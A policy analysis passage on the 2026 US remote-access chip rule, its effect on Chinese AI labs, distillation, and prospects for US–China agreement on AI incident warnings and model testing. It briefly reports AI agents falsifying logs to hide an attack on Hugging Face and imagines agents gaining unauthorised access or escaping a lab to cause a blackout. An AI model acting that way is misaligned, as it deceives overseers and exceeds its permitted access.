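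The Commerce Department's rule, in force since 19 November 2026, aims to stop this. It requires a licence when a company knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each H100 sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for training, 750 of them would need about two years for a training run as large as China's largest so far. Small companies can therefore keep renting chips for ordinary work, but without a licence a developer cannot rent enough to train a flagship model.

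The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns, if it starts using them for such a customer. It also applies to training a model for a Chinese company and handing over the result, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the US.

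The rule may not survive in its present form. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale infers from the Bureau of Industry and Security's support for the Remote Access Security Act that the bureau had thought it needed a new law. The firm also sees signs of a split in the government, because the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) pointedly describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council.

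The reported effects on Chinese release dates are large, but they come from unnamed sources. Reuters reported delays to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 in a 26 November story carried by The Business Times. One person familiar with Moonshot said the company expected the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power, which had not happened. Another unnamed person said Moonshot was looking for capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot responded to Reuters.

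The chip rule cannot explain why GLM-5.5 was late in the first place, because Z.ai had planned to release the model in November and the rule took effect only on the 19th. One of Reuters' sources attributed part of the delay to US companies' growing success in stopping distillation. The rule could still lengthen the delay by slowing the rest of the training. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that Z.ai says performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters, so the company was still making progress.

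Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because getting data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become harder. If that is true, defences at Anthropic and OpenAI only partly solve the problem of distillation.

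Two analysts think measures against distillation and limits on overseas computing both put real pressure on Chinese AI companies. Chan told VOA that measures against distillation slow updates in the near term because they affect post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks. Limits on overseas computing would do more to slow pretraining, which builds a flagship model's basic abilities. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese hardware. Chan expects the gap with US models to widen in the near term, but thinks the pressure could make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

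The estimates are not strictly comparable, because some concern one product and others a whole development cycle, but they give a sense of scale.

| Cause | Who loses time | Reported or possible delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing rules | US developers | Three to six days | Calculated from Alexander's 2 percent |
| Voluntary review under Order 14409 | US developers | Up to 30 days before release, less if it runs alongside other tests | Text of the order |
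| American AI Security Act | US developers | Up to 60 days before release | Text of a bill |
| June order on Fable 5 | Anthropic and its customers | 18 days offline | Public record |
| Early Chinese approvals, 2023 | Some Chinese developers | Several months | Sheehan |
| Complete loss of overseas computing | Moonshot | Six months or more per major release | One unnamed person's account |

### When the fear would be right

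Fear of falling behind would be justified if the lead were small, the rules were burdensome and the rival did not adopt similar limits. The lead is already small for some skills. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits after about four months, so a 60-day review could use up half of such a lead. But the NSA would have the US model during the review, and the developer could keep working on the next one. The delay would cost the company sales and keep the model from other defenders, but the country would still have the capability.

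A rule that delays development can erode a country's lead far more over time than one that delays only release. Suppose US developers are eight months ahead and each new model spends an extra month in review before release. If research continues during the review, their lead in released models falls to seven months and stays there. If the rule also stops staff from using each finished model to build its successor, the developers could lose another month with every generation and have no lead after eight generations. A rule on internal use therefore needs more care than a release review, even though some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release.

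Alexander accepts that the fear of losing the lead through regulation could become reasonable if safety rules grew strict enough to slow US developers substantially and China solved its chip shortage. He expects China to solve it in the 2030s, but it could happen sooner. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If it can, the United States will have less room for serious mistakes in its own rules.

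Chinese developers already face heavier release requirements than American ones, though these mostly concern content. A burdensome US review of model capabilities would put American companies at a disadvantage if Beijing let its developers publish equally dangerous models without one. The disadvantage would shrink if China required cyber tests before developers could publish model weights.

In late 2026 these conditions do not all hold at once. The overall lead is still measured in months, the US rules in force impose little burden, and chip controls are probably slowing China's largest developers. An emergency order like the one in June is harder to judge, because nobody knows beforehand how long it will last. That order kept Fable 5 offline for eighteen days, which made little difference to an eight-month lead, but Commerce had set no end date and could have kept the model offline for much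 longer.

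## Could Washington and Beijing agree on when to act?

The two governments have promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and they may well do so. They are much further from agreeing on which abilities should lead either of them to review or stop a model. Their leaders discussed AI when they met in May, September and November 2026, but they are not known to have agreed on a threshold, test or list of dangerous abilities.

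### Three summits and two names for one dialogue

AI came up during Trump's May visit to Xi Jinping in Beijing mainly because of Mythos, according to The Cairo Review essay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the visit that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would work out how to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors (quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*). Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit. A month later, Washington had still issued no statement of its own, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026).

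Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads China's trade talks with the United States, prepared the next summit, which was held in Washington in late September. Xinhua described their exchanges on AI as "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit, the White House announced a channel for defusing serious AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. It did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

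The White House calls the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese press calls them the China–US AI Dialogue. The two accounts otherwise match, describing an incident channel and talks on risks and benefits. But the American name could make a written agreement ambiguous, because safety researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. A joint rule on "super intelligence" would need to specify which models it covers.

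In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. A day later Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. He had long argued that regulation would help China (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

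The most specific result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later in the same interview to "no major military operation". A drone strike on a single truck would fall under the first wording but perhaps not the second. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding also does not address whether a company may release a model that is good at hacking.

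It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue, due by November, took place. Both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which counts a September session led by Bessent and He as the first round. The leaders' hour-long session in Shenzhen was probably not meant to replace it, because five days later a Caixin commentary still said the next round was scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

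### From warnings to joint restraint

Coordination could range from a phone call after an accident to a joint decision to hold back a model. Closer coordination requires the governments to reveal more.

| Step | What each side would have to tell the other | Could the other side check? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of incidents | What happened, which systems are in danger and how to stop it | Sometimes, if the damage reaches its own territory |
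| Share test methods | The tasks, the scoring and how to get a model's best performance | Whether a method works, but not whether the other side uses it |
| Agree which abilities call for review | The thresholds, and evidence that reviews take place | Partly, by testing models it can download or use online |
| Hold back releases together | That a model exists, what it can do and who is using it | Published weights are easy to see, secret use is not |

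Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks a likely threshold is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more warnings, but it would give the two sides practice before a serious incident.

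Triolo also says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Suppose an agent that a California company is testing breaks into a hospital's records in Chengdu. The company might not have to tell California for days, and no comparable federal law would require it to tell Washington. The official responsible for calling Beijing might therefore learn of the attack from Beijing. The two sides could use the four severity levels in China's emergency guidelines as a first draft of a shared threshold.

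Even an honest warning could mislead the other side if it relied on falsified logs. Agents built on OpenAI's models tried to hide their attack on Hugging Face by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Deliberate attacks are harder to address, because a government that ordered one has no reason to report it. The other government could use the channel to ask whether an attack was an accident, but would then have to decide whether to believe the answer.

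Sharing test methods, the step Bessent described on 10 November, doesn't require either side to hand over a model. Testers in both countries could run the same tasks on a model that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.3, and compare their scores. If the scores differed, they could look for the reason without either government revealing anything about its own unreleased systems.

The arrangement would be lopsided, though. American officials can download the leading Chinese models, while Chinese officials asked for access to Mythos and did not get it, according to ChinaFile. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers think they need access to a system to assess its safety, and that people in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology. Both could be right, since an evaluator with enough access to a closed model could also learn to imitate it.

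In his Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the US-China AI dialogue turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system. Biology may be the easiest place to begin. Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and chemical dangers may offer the most manageable early agenda, because neither country wants the relevant knowledge to spread to third parties. The US also has experience in this area, because Energy Department laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

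A contributor to ChinaFile suggests the two countries might agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA or to require safeguards in models. Screening would be easier to check, because either government could in principle place a suspicious test order and see whether the supplier filled it. An outsider would learn less from checking a model's safeguards, since the developer might use a different version at home.

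Joint restraint would be the most valuable step but also the least likely. If both governments promised to keep the weights of Mythos-class models unpublished for six months, the leading US developers would give up almost nothing, because they keep their best models closed anyway. Moonshot and Z.ai would lose the attention and borrowed computing power that publication brings. Beijing would presumably want something in return, such as access to chips, which Washington tightened again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

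Withholding a model from the public would also not reassure the other government. The Cairo Review essay mentions reports from June that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. From Beijing's point of view, a US promise not to sell such a model would not stop its most dangerous user, the NSA. China could keep using an unreleased model in the same way, and neither government could easily detect the other's use.

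### Who would answer the call?

Officials on both sides suspect that the other side wants safety talks for another purpose. American critics expect Beijing to use them mainly to complain about export controls, ChinaFile reports. According to the Cairo Review essay, when US companies argue both that advanced AI needs strict safety rules and that America must stay ahead of China, Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that the rules are part of the effort to hold China back.

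Bessent combined the two aims in the interview about military AI, when he said US laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He may be right about the attacks, but a Chinese official who heard this would have trouble telling a proposal to make models safer from a proposal to make Chinese models weaker.

Secrecy makes agreement especially hard on cyber capabilities, which were what first worried Washington. The benchmark under Order 14409 is classified because an exact threshold could show an adversary what US agencies consider dangerous and, by implication, what they can already do or defend against. American officials can't agree on a common threshold with Beijing while keeping their own secret, unless they negotiate a separate, cruder one.

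Even with more trust, the two governments would struggle to find the right people to send. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the officials who know how to test models are not the ones who can block them. CAISI has the most testing experience in the US government but no power over releases. The NSA has influence and technical skill, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for talks with China. The White House cyber director's office wanted the lead on frontier models, but Trump has since replaced its head. Bessent leads the dialogue because it grew out of his trade negotiations, though his department has only a small staff for it.

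In China, the CAC approves AI services before launch, but its tests concern content. The foreign ministry represents the country in AI talks but lacks the rank to direct the CAC, the economic planners or the army. CAISI's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes. Some of them, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US trade blacklist, which would complicate a joint project.

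If CAISI found that a new Chinese model could hack into power stations, it could call an institute that would understand the evidence but could not delay the release. It could also ask the Treasury to call He Lifeng, who could take the matter to the leadership but would need someone to explain the evidence to him. The warning might arrive in time, but only if several agencies in each capital passed it along quickly and accurately.

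One reason to leave the talks with Bessent and He is that both have direct access to their presidents, unlike the diplomats who held the first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Those talks did not continue after the administration in Washington changed. But the present dialogue depends on the trade relationship. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a new dispute over tariffs or chips could stop the AI talks too.

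### Are narrow agreements worth having?

People who expect useful narrow agreements can point to one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. As of June 2026, Asia Society considered it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It didn't restrict either side's weapons programmes, which probably made it easier to accept. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for talks with a more modest aim, to get the two governments into the habit of talking before something goes wrong.

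Sceptics note that the summits produced little. KJZZ reported that the November trip resulted mostly in agreements to keep talking. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is difficult because China trails the United States in AI but is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

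These views differ mainly on whether small steps lead to larger ones. McGuire accepts that talks can build confidence, and Asia Society, though it takes the dialogue seriously, expects a working arrangement to take at least one to two years. The Lima statement is weak evidence that small steps do lead to larger ones. A spoken promise on other military uses followed two years later, but only their subject connects them, and neither has led to an agreement on which models to review. An incident channel would be worth having even if it led to no further agreement, because a misinterpreted cyberattack between two nuclear powers could do enormous harm.

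### Copying without a treaty

The two countries could also end up with similar rules without signing anything, if each copied what the other did after a scare. Beijing seems to have copied Washington once already, when it put the Biden administration's computing threshold for export controls into its own draft. If Chinese officials let new dangers appear in American models first, they would have many more chances to copy American remedies.

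But each government can copy only the measures that the other has made public. Washington's most visible acts on frontier AI in 2026 were the June letter and the November chip rule, both of which restrict foreigners. It has not published its framework for examining what models can do. In China, Americans can see content tests, which they have no use for, and a draft list of controlled exports. Each government therefore has plenty of export controls to copy but very few tests of dangerous capability. California's law is an exception. It is public, and researchers proposing safety policies for China have already drawn on it.

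Agreement would also depend on the kind of incident. If an agent escaped from a US laboratory during a test and cut off electricity in Ohio, Washington would have no foreign enemy to exclude. The obvious remedy would be a rule on how companies isolate models they are testing. Beijing could adopt the same rule without weakening its position much, and each country would benefit from the other's caution because an escaped agent can cross borders.

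If Chinese hackers used an American model to rob American banks, Washington would probably cut off foreign users. Beijing might respond by limiting foreigners' access to its own best models. The two countries' rules would then look very similar, but neither would require companies to test their models for hacking ability or fix the problems they found.

One way to tell these outcomes apart is to ask whether a rule would still apply to a model that a company offered only in its own country. A required hacking test would still apply, but China's draft export controls would not. The June letter as written would not apply either, except for its effect on foreigners living in the United States.

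Each government's regulatory habits would slow even the more useful kind of copying. Another ChinaFile contributor observes that both have regulated generative AI much as they regulated the internet, China through detailed control of information and markets, and the United States through lawsuits, existing agencies and voluntary measures. After the blackout in Ohio, Beijing might write a standard within months while Congress was still holding hearings.

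Washington could encourage a better kind of imitation by publishing its August framework and keeping only the benchmark secret. Beijing could then study an American safety procedure, and Chinese regulators who wanted cyber tests could show their superiors that the leading AI power already used them.
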